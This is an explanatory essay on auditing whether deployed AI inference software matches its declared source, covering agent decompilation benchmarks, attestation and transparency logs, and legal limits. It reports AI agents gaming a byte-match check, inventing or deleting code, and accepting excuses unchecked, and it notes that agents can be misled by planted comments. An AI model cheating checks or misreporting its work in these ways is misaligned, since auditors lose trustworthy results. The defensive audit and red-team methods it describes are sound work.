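*The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (August 2026) introduced SRE-Bench, the main measure of how well agents understand unfamiliar binaries. Experts spent over 5,000 hours writing its 19 private programs, which average about 16,900 lines. The programs include network protocols, firmware, games, file compression and malware. Compiling them in different ways produced 262 binaries. Each binary has six tasks (1,572 in total) with answers that software can grade.

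According to Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026), the benchmark's leaderboard, every agent works through one command line with the same tools, including Ghidra, angr, the debugger GDB and programs that trace a running process. The capability score is the share of all tasks that an agent completes. A second score is the share of binaries it fully solves, which requires completing all six of a binary's tasks. In the first results, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with a capability score of 61.4% and 31.5% of binaries fully solved.

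Newer models do much better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives these results:

| Model | One attempt | Within four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.9% | 68.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5% | not given |

Sol's 55.9% matches neither of its earlier scores. OpenAI's percentages are probably for fully solved binaries, judging by its figure for Opus 5. Vals AI's breakdown by type of program implies that Opus 5 fully solved about 12% of the binaries and completed about 31% of the tasks. Sol may have scored higher in OpenAI's test because OpenAI reports each model's best result at any effort setting.

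Compiler optimisation and static linking made relatively little difference to the agents, although both make a binary harder for people to read. That is encouraging for an audit of release builds. DAPLab, a Columbia University research group that worked on the benchmark, takes the result as a sign that agents match patterns instead of reasoning about what the code means. Another possible reason is that agents can run the program, and an optimised program gives the same results as an unoptimised one.

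About half of the binaries in SRE-Bench are protected against analysis, for example by scrambled control flow, encrypted strings or code that detects a debugger. Ordinary releases of llama.cpp have none of these protections, so the benchmark is harder than auditing llama.cpp in that respect. But llama.cpp has about 24 times as many lines of code as the average program in the benchmark.

### Correct answers and equivalence

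An agent can answer every question about a binary correctly and still miss a divergence from the source, because the six tasks cover only what somebody thought to ask. If asked what `apply_temperature` does, it could reply that the function divides each score by the temperature if the temperature is above 0. A grader would accept that answer for the clean version and probably for the altered one.

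The four-attempt score also needs careful interpretation, because SRE-Bench has an answer key and counts one correct attempt in four as a success. An auditor has no key for an unknown binary. Extra attempts still help to find a change, because the auditor can confirm a reported difference by running both versions, but four reports of "no difference" don't prove that the versions match.

Four attempts by the same model are also weaker evidence than four independent opinions. If Sol's attempts had been independent, each with a 55.9% chance of success, at least one of four would have succeeded on about 96% of binaries (1 − 0.441^4). The actual figure was 68.7%, because Sol tended to fail repeatedly on the same binaries. An auditor who wants a second opinion should use a different model or method.

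ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, comes closer to testing equivalence. According to Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, the agent gets a compiled program and its documentation, can run the program but not read it, and has to write a replacement. Hidden tests then compare the two programs' behaviour, and a task counts as resolved only if every test passes. Four leading models spent between 23% and 34% of their actions running the original program. But an agent that can't read the machine code would have no particular reason to try a list of more than 31,000 scores.

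### A shooter rebuilt from its binary

*500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes the largest published trial of agents on a real program. Heumann and several collaborators tried to turn the 2009 video game *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* back into accurate, readable C++.

In the first month, three agents decompiled about 80% of the game with IDA Pro, and a fourth reviewed their work. Much of the code was wrong, even though it was very readable and the game started, displayed its main menu and loaded maps. The agents had used incorrect types and function signatures, invented some logic, and removed other logic as unnecessary. They had also replaced simple reads of configuration variables with table lookups that took far longer.

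The reviewing agent missed these problems partly because nobody had defined what counted as correct, and partly because it tended to accept the reasons other agents gave in their comments for departing from the original without checking the binary.

Heumann concluded that the agents needed an automatic pass-or-fail test for each function, so the team added a byte-for-byte comparison with the original machine code. According to Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens*, the agents first tried to cheat this check, but by October 2026 they had reconstructed 99% of the game's functions, and 83% matched the original exactly. Heumann estimated that the project used 600 to 700 billion tokens in three months. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* reports that the team was running 17 agents by the end.

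This method gets stuck on the remaining functions. Lewis had the same trouble with *Snowboard Kids 2*, a Nintendo 64 game. *The Long Tail of LLM-Assisted Decompilation* (Lewis, 2026) describes how agents quickly raised the share of matched code from 25% to 58%, then slowed and stalled at about 75%. A later project on the first *Snowboard Kids* matched every function in 84 days. *Decompiling a Nintendo 64 Game in 84 Days* (Lewis, 2026) credits experience and human help as well as AI, with experts stepping in on about 4.8% of the commits that matched functions. Understanding what a function did generally wasn't the difficulty.

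An auditor has a large advantage over these projects because they already have the declared source. For each function that differs after a rebuild, an agent can start from the declared version and edit it until it compiles to the shipped bytes. The auditor can then report those edits as the difference between the declared and shipped code. For `apply_temperature`, the agent would have to add the line that raises token 31,000's score. If it instead edited the recovered code to match the declared source, it would delete that line.

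Some edits will be harmless, such as reordering an expression to suit a slightly different compiler, so the auditor still has to judge each one. The check must also reject shortcuts, because an agent could get a perfect match by pasting the original machine code into the C file as raw bytes, which would not help the auditor understand the code.

### Slack, Finder and a backdoor

In November 2026 the security company Intezer reported that its agents had rebuilt source code for three programs: the messaging app Slack, Apple's file manager Finder, and TinyTurla-NG, a backdoor used for spying. Intezer required the code to be readable, resemble what a person would write, compile only from what the agents wrote, contain no bundled third-party libraries and behave identically to the original (Zorz, 2026, *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack*).

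The rebuilt Slack worked well enough for the researchers to add a text-completion feature. However, it is weak evidence that agents can reverse engineer machine code, because they worked from Slack's minified client code, which is compressed and hard to read but still program text. The agents also had to write their own server because Slack's can't be downloaded. The rebuilt Finder still had gaps in areas such as online-only files and sync status.

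Intezer published detailed numbers only for the backdoor:

| | Original | Rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| File size in bytes | 291,840 | 296,960 |
| Functions | 1,041 | 1,072 |
| Functions that BinDiff paired | 1,034 | 1,034 |

BinDiff, a tool that compares the structure of two binaries, rated the original and rebuilt binaries 92.8% similar. The researchers called this "a statement about shape", but it may not even show how well the agents reproduced the program's structure. The agents wrote about 3,100 lines, fewer than three for each function in the rebuilt file, so most of the functions probably came from standard libraries that the compiler added. Those functions would match however well the agents had done.

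Intezer checked behaviour separately. It used the decompiler Binary Ninja to convert each rebuilt function and its original into a readable form of machine code, then compared the two. This comparison is closer to what an audit needs, but it doesn't run either program, so it could miss a decompiler error that appears in both versions.

### When the model already knows the source

SRE-Bench's developers wrote all its programs from scratch because an agent may recognise a public program instead of analysing it. Vals AI notes that an open-source program stays recognisable after small changes, and that even a rough idea of what a binary is helps an agent a lot in interpreting it.

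An agent auditing llama.cpp has this problem too, because it can recognize the code both from its training data and from the copy of the source that the auditor usually supplies. Recognition inflates benchmark scores, and in an audit it can cause a false match, just as when an LLM decompiler writes a function from memory.

An agent can miss an extra line in the decompiled code if it expects the usual function and stops reading. Vetto points out that a model can't necessarily write out a program it saw in training, which is a fair point about large programs, but an agent can make this mistake without being able to write out the whole program.

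Agents can settle on a wrong interpretation even of a program they haven't seen. Red Sky Alliance's *Beyond Vulnerability Discovery* describes tests on the malware sample fast16. At best, the models decided it was a rootkit (software that hides an intruder's presence) and couldn't move beyond that interpretation, which had also misled most human analysts at first. The same models were much more useful as assistants. With Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, a less experienced analyst could do in eight to ten hours what had taken an expert three weeks.

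A dishonest developer could mislead the agent. Heumann's reviewing agent accepted excuses that other agents had written in good faith. In an audit, the developer writes the comments in the declared source and controls the text strings in the shipped file. A comment could falsely claim, for example, that the compiler adds a small correction to one score. The auditor should remove comments from the source before an agent reads it.

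Splitting the work also helps. One agent can describe the shipped function without seeing the source or any names, and another can compare that description with the published version. A script can then list every instruction that the description doesn't account for. The best safeguard is to compile whatever code the agent recovers. If a model reproduces the clean `apply_temperature` from memory, the compiled result won't match the shipped bytes.

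### Planting known changes

An auditor can measure how often an agent misses changes by planting some. The test uses rebuilt copies of the declared source, so the auditor knows exactly what is in each one:

1. Choose 60 functions at random and make one small change to each, such as a different constant, a missing check, a reversed comparison or an extra line that runs only on rare inputs.
2. Compile each change into a separate copy with the developer's flags, and confirm by running it that the change survived optimisation and causes a divergence.
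3. Choose another 60 functions and leave them unchanged.
4. Strip the copies, mix them up, and give them to the agent with the same instructions and source as in the real audit.
5. Count the changes that the agent found and the unchanged functions that it wrongly reported.

The unchanged functions are necessary because an agent that reports a problem every time would otherwise get a perfect score. False alarms also take up experts' time, and a 2% rate would produce about 40 of them in an audit of 2,000 functions.

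To find out whether memory causes the misses, the auditor can repeat the test with newly written functions of similar size and difficulty, and similar changes. The agent gets the source of these functions too, but can't have seen them in training. If it finds, say, 57 of 60 changes in the new functions but only 42 of 60 in llama.cpp's, memory is the likely explanation. If it does equally well on both, memory is probably not the main problem.

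Even an agent that finds all 60 planted changes could miss up to about 5% of similar changes, at 95% confidence. A real attacker would look for changes that agents find difficult to detect, so the planted changes should come from someone trying to beat the agent. They should also be new for each test, because published examples can end up in training data.

### A rough estimate of the cost

Nobody appears to have published the cost of an audit like this. The estimate below is for one CPU release of llama.cpp, and most of it rests on assumptions:

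| Item | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Functions in the release | 20,000 (405,000 lines of C and C++, at about 20 lines each) |
| Agent passes over each function that differs | 3 |
| Steps in a pass | 50, with an average of 60,000 tokens of context |
| New text in a pass | 100,000 tokens |
| Text that the model writes in a pass | 15,000 tokens |
| Planted-change tests | 240 functions, also with 3 passes each |
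| Functions that need an expert | 5%, at two hours each |
| Expert time for the rebuild and test harness | 150 hours |
| Expert's rate | $150 an hour |

The 5% is close to the share of commits that needed expert help in Lewis's second project. For the model, Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, gives the prices of Claude Opus 5.5 per million tokens: $0.20 to reread text from the cache, $5 to add text to the cache and $20 for output. One pass over one function would then cost:

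```
rereading:   50 × 60,000 tokens at $0.20 per million   = $0.60
new text:    100,000 tokens at $5 per million          = $0.50
output:      15,000 tokens at $20 per million          = $0.30
total                                                  = $1.40
```

The total depends mostly on how many functions the rebuild already accounts for:

| Functions that match after a rebuild | Left to examine | Model | Experts | Total |
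|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 200 | $1,800 | $25,500 | about $27,000 |
| 90% | 2,000 | $9,400 | $52,500 | about $62,000 |
| 50% | 10,000 | $43,000 | $172,500 | about $216,000 |

People cost more than the model in every row. GPT-6 Astra's input and output prices are 2.5 times those of Opus 5.5. Using it might raise the model cost in the middle row to about $23,500, still less than half the cost of the experts. OpenAI also warns that Astra's safety checks sometimes interrupt legitimate security work.

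Two published figures suggest that the estimate for the model is plausible. In Vals AI's chart, what appear to be Sol's runs on 13 optimised, stripped and unprotected C and C++ binaries had a median cost of about $31. At that rate, answering questions about a program 24 times as large would cost about $750, but this would not cover accounting for every function. At the other extreme, Heumann put the cost of rebuilding a whole game without its source at about €1,200 with subscriptions, or $200,000 or more without them.

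The estimate leaves out GPU kernels, closed vendor libraries and formal proofs, any of which could cost more than the rest of the audit. Later releases should be cheaper to check, since the auditor can reuse the test harness and examine only the functions whose machine code has changed.

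## Whether the audited binary is the one that runs

Anyone who downloads llama.cpp can hash their copy to check that it is the file the auditor examined, but people who send prompts to a company's server have no copy to hash. The company could give the auditor a binary with the clean `apply_temperature` and run one with the altered version, and the auditor couldn't detect this by examining their copy. Asking the server for a hash of its software doesn't help, because an altered server can send the hash of the clean file.

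Testing the service from outside is a poor way to check which binary is running, because the auditor would have to know which of 32,000 tokens to suspect. If the auditor already suspected token 31,000 and knew it should come up 1% of the time at some point in an answer, a few thousand answers would be enough to tell 1% from 1.6%. Attestation is a more direct check, in which the server's hardware signs a statement of what software the machine has loaded.

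### From a running machine to a public log

Details vary between services, but the process usually goes like this:

1. As the machine starts, each stage hashes the next piece of software before running it. The hardware combines the hashes into a single value, the measurement.
2. The hardware signs the measurement with a private key that ordinary software can't read. The signed statement also covers a public encryption key, whose private half stays inside the protected part of the machine.
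3. The user's device checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate, then looks for the measurement in a public log of software releases.
4. If the log contains the measurement, the device encrypts the prompt with that public key and sends it. Otherwise it sends nothing.

A common way to combine the hashes is to chain them. With a hash function *H* and a fixed starting value *m0*, three pieces of software give:

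```
m1 = H(m0, hash of the boot loader)
m2 = H(m1, hash of the operating system)
m3 = H(m2, hash of the inference program)
```

Changing one byte of the inference program changes *m3*. The altered program can't restore the old value, because the hardware lets software extend the chain but not rewrite it. The company also can't copy a clean server's statement to another machine, because that machine wouldn't have the private key needed to read the prompts.

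The log is usually a tree of hashes. For four releases with measurements *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the top of the tree is:

```
root = H( H(a, b), H(c, d) )
```

To prove that *c* is in the log, the operator supplies *d* and *H*(*a*, *b*), and the device recalculates the root. In a log with a million entries, this proof takes about 20 hashes. Anyone who kept an earlier root can also demand proof that the new tree still contains every old entry. The operator could still show one tree to users and another to researchers, so somebody has to compare the roots that different people receive.

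An entry in the log doesn't mean anyone has examined the software. If a company logged a release containing the altered `apply_temperature`, users' devices would accept it. But the company couldn't run that release without leaving a permanent record, and if it also publishes the file, an auditor can decompile the version in use.

### What Apple publishes

Private Cloud Compute (PCC) is Apple's service for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which introduced the design in 2024, promises that devices will send data only to servers whose measurements match a release in the public log. Apple publishes much more about these servers than AI companies usually do:

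| Part of PCC | What outsiders get |
|---|---|
| Measurements of all code on the server | entries in a public log |
| Operating system, applications and other executables | binaries of every production release |
| Boot loader and security-processor firmware | included in the images, unencrypted |
| Source code | selected security components |
| Models | demonstration models for research |

Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes a Virtual Research Environment that boots a release of the server software on an ordinary Mac. Researchers can use it to check the log's consistency, run a demonstration model, and modify or debug the software. Apple adapted the kernel and start-up process to run in a virtual machine, but says the rest of the software runs as it does on a real server. An auditor could therefore pause a function in a debugger and test it, as with a local copy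 of llama.cpp. Apple also offers up to $100,000 to anyone who uses a privileged position on the network to make a server run code that its attestation doesn't cover.

Matching these binaries to source is much harder. The four source projects Apple named at release cover attestation, requests from the user's device, log filtering and the research tools. None of them is the inference engine, so an auditor looking for an undeclared 0.5 would have machine code but probably no source to compare it with. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) report in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* that outsiders can't reproduce the builds and that the binaries have no symbols. The published repository is mainly in Swift, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Private Cloud Compute (PCC)*, whereas most decompiler trials use C.

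PCC therefore gives auditors good evidence of which file is running, but they still have to work out what the file does. Apple also allows itself up to 90 days after logging a release to publish the binaries, unless the relevant software updates come out sooner. A release could therefore serve users for nearly three months before outsiders can examine it.

### A check that the service skips

Dittmar and colleagues found a case in which PCC's running service behaves differently from its published source. A device presents two tokens to prove that it may use PCC. One is for a single request, and the other lasts longer and is tied to the device's eligibility. The published server code verifies a signature on the longer-lived token. The researchers sent real requests with parts of that token replaced by zeros. The service rejected tokens with a blank challenge or key identifier but accepted those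 with a blank signature.

The service also accepted some single-use tokens between two and five times. It accepted pairs of tokens from different devices, even though Apple's documentation described a check that they belonged together. The missing signature check did not let anyone in without a valid single-use token. When the researchers reported their findings, Apple clarified its documentation but did not change the checks.

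Possible innocent explanations include the servers running a different version of the code from the one in the repository, or a setting switching the check off. ConductAtlas, which records changes to companies' published documents, captured a contents list for Apple's security guide that includes properties Apple can change while a server is running. An auditor could look for the signature check in the released binary and trace what controls it. Comparing the server's measurement with the log wouldn't reveal the problem, because the log identifies the binary but doesn't record everything the binary does.

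### What a measurement can leave out

WhatsApp's Private Processing shows such gaps in more detail, because two security companies examined it before launch and published their findings. The service runs AI features such as message summaries in confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor encrypts to prevent Meta from reading it. Meta (2025) set the goal that any attempt to weaken this protection should either stop the service or become publicly discoverable. NCC Group reported 21 findings and Trail of Bits reported 28, according to heise online's *Writing Help*.

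*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports a 12-engineer-week review by Trail of Bits, which had full access to the source code and the deployed machines. The reviewers found no sign that Meta could read messages during processing or kept them afterwards. But eight of their 28 findings were high severity, and several concerned data that the measurement didn't cover.

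Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a configuration file that the virtual machine loaded after the hardware had taken the attestation measurement. An insider could have used the file to set `LD_PRELOAD`, which tells Linux to load a chosen library before a program's other libraries. Functions in that library can replace others of the same name. If an inference engine called `apply_temperature` from a dynamic library, a preloaded library could supply the version that adds 0.5. The audited file would be intact on disk and the attestation would still be valid. Meta now restricts the characters allowed in environment variables and checks for dangerous variables.

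Another gap was in the tables that describe a machine's hardware to its operating system. The software that manages the virtual machines could have supplied false tables, listing devices with access to memory that was supposed to be private. Meta added a boot loader that verifies the tables. According to Trail of Bits, Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 problems before launch and partly fixed four. The other eight were of low or informational severity.

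A company could also favour token 31,000 without touching the program at all:

| Outside the program file | Possible change | A safeguard in use |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | a higher fixed number for the token in the last layer | Apple protects model files in the same way as code |
| Configuration | a default logit bias of 0.5 | Meta restricts environment variables |
| Prompts | a standing instruction to recommend the brand | Cloudflare logs hashes of WhatsApp's prompts |
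| Code compiled at run time | an altered kernel in the cache | Apple's own servers block new code at run time |
| Later updates | a new release with the extra line | the public log records each release |

NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) describes the log of prompt hashes that the network company Cloudflare maintains. An auditor can use a hash to detect that a prompt has changed, but needs the text to know what the prompt contains. Likewise, an auditor who has the right hash for the production model's weights but has only demonstration models can't test how the production model behaves.

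Files that store model weights can also contain code. Hess and colleagues found that WhatsApp's servers loaded models from pickle files, a Python format that can include instructions that run during loading. An auditor should treat such a file as a program unless the server uses a restricted loader.

An audit becomes less useful as the software is updated, because the auditor's verdict applies to one measurement, while users' devices generally accept any approved release. Auditors should therefore publish the exact measurements they examined, and cautious clients could refuse any others. At WhatsApp, three of the reported issues would have made it hard for researchers to list every image that handled user data. Meta fixed those, but Hess and colleagues also wanted it to set a maximum delay between logging an image and publishing it.

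Outsiders couldn't rebuild WhatsApp's software images from public source, and in 2026 Trail of Bits still described full reproducibility as a challenge. Attestable builds could show which source an image was built from without an exact rebuild, but they would help outsiders only if Meta published that source.

### Relying on a hired auditor

Google's Private AI Compute, which runs Gemini models on Google's own chips, launched with less public evidence. For the first release, Google relied on a design review by an outside auditor, NCC Group, and planned deeper independent checks for later. NCC Group (2025) reported reasonable coverage overall but limited coverage of some components, including the transparency log and the attestation between the front-end services and the model servers. Both matter for linking an audited file to the service.

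NCC Group also found that timing differences in the relay that hides users' network addresses could identify users under certain conditions. Google considered the risk low because traffic from many users adds noise, according to The Hacker News (2025).

*A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) grades such systems by whether the company, a third party or the wider community reviews them. A hired reviewer may see more than the public ever will, as Hess and colleagues did at Meta. But outsiders can't repeat the review, and it covers the system only as it was on particular dates. Apple's approach lets anyone examine later releases, though it doesn't guarantee that anyone will.

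### Limits of the hardware

Attestation depends on nobody being able to extract the signing key or read the protected memory. This is hard to guarantee because the company running the service has physical possession of the machines. Hess and colleagues note that AMD's technology, which WhatsApp uses, isn't designed to withstand advanced physical attacks such as tampering with memory or inducing faults in the chip. They also found that WhatsApp's attestation wasn't tied to Meta's own machines, so a compromised AMD processor from elsewhere might have passed as one of Meta's servers. They advised keeping custody records for each processor and fitting the servers with tamper-evident protection. Meta has since begun publishing the identities of authorised machines in external logs.

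Old attestations and old firmware are also risks. WhatsApp's attestations originally contained nothing specific to the current connection, so an attacker who broke into one protected machine and took its connection keys could have kept using its attestation to impersonate a genuine server. Meta now includes a random value from the user's device in each attestation. The app also used to accept whatever firmware version the server reported, but now checks it against AMD's signed certificate.

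The GPUs have to be checked as well as the main processor. At the time of the review, WhatsApp's model servers didn't verify the attestation from their NVIDIA GPUs.

PCC has a different weakness, because Apple designs the chips, certifies them and runs the service. A commenter quoted in *Security Research on Private Cloud Compute* (2024) argues that Apple could certify a key created outside any genuine chip, and that nobody could detect this remotely. Apple's safeguards include photographing server components at high resolution and having an outside observer monitor the checks on arriving servers. These make secret tampering harder, but the commenter seems right to object that the observer works within a process Apple controls.

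Apple's newer arrangement partly answers this question. In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that some requests would run on Google Cloud with Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. For components that could leak user data if compromised, the attestation relies on at least two independent hardware vendors, so forging it should require compromising both. Apple also keeps an append-only record of the hardware. According to *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026), Apple and Google built an open-source host stack, the software that runs underneath the virtual machines. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over the summer and promised to publish all the binaries.

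### Access and permission to decompile

An outsider auditing a remote service needs the exact software image, its configuration and prompts, and a way to recalculate the measurement from them. Hess and colleagues recommended that Meta release tools for running its images on public cloud services and checking their measurements against the log. The auditor also needs the weights, or at least a way to test the production model.

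Live testing can be difficult even with a cooperative company. PCC has no public interface for custom prompts, so Dittmar and colleagues had to switch off two security features on a Mac to send their own. One longer-lived token allowed about 1,000 requests a day, but as few as 400 in a row could trigger a block of one to two months. These limits allow too few random tests to rule out rare differences.

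Permission to decompile depends on the component. llama.cpp's MIT licence lets people use and modify the program, so decompiling an official build should raise few problems. Closed components are harder. NVIDIA's 2020 licence, for example, bans decompilation. Apple invites researchers to inspect PCC's binaries but releases the source under a limited-use licence, which another commenter in the 2024 collection says lasts 90 days.

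In the European Union, the Software Directive of 2009 lets a lawful user observe, study and test a program while running it, and a contract can't remove that right. Decompilation is protected more narrowly. Article 6 allows it without the owner's permission when it is indispensable for making another program work with the first, and forbids using the results for other purposes. In *Top System v Belgium* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice also allowed a lawful purchaser to decompile a program to correct errors that affect its operation, subject to any contract terms on error correction. Neither rule clearly covers an auditor who only wants to compare a binary with its source, so differential testing, which relies on the right to observe and test a running program, is legally safer.

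US courts have sometimes treated decompilation as fair use, but have also enforced contracts that prohibit it. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act also restricts bypassing technical locks such as encryption. An exemption adopted in October 2024, which lasts until October 2027, allows good-faith security research on lawfully acquired devices, or on other computers with the owner's or operator's authorisation. It probably covers looking for a backdoor, but it might not cover looking for a hidden brand preference, because it is limited to security flaws and the government rejected a proposed exemption for research into bias and other problems in generative AI in the same round. The security exemption doesn't override contracts or computer-misuse law, so an auditor of a remote service should get the operator's written permission.
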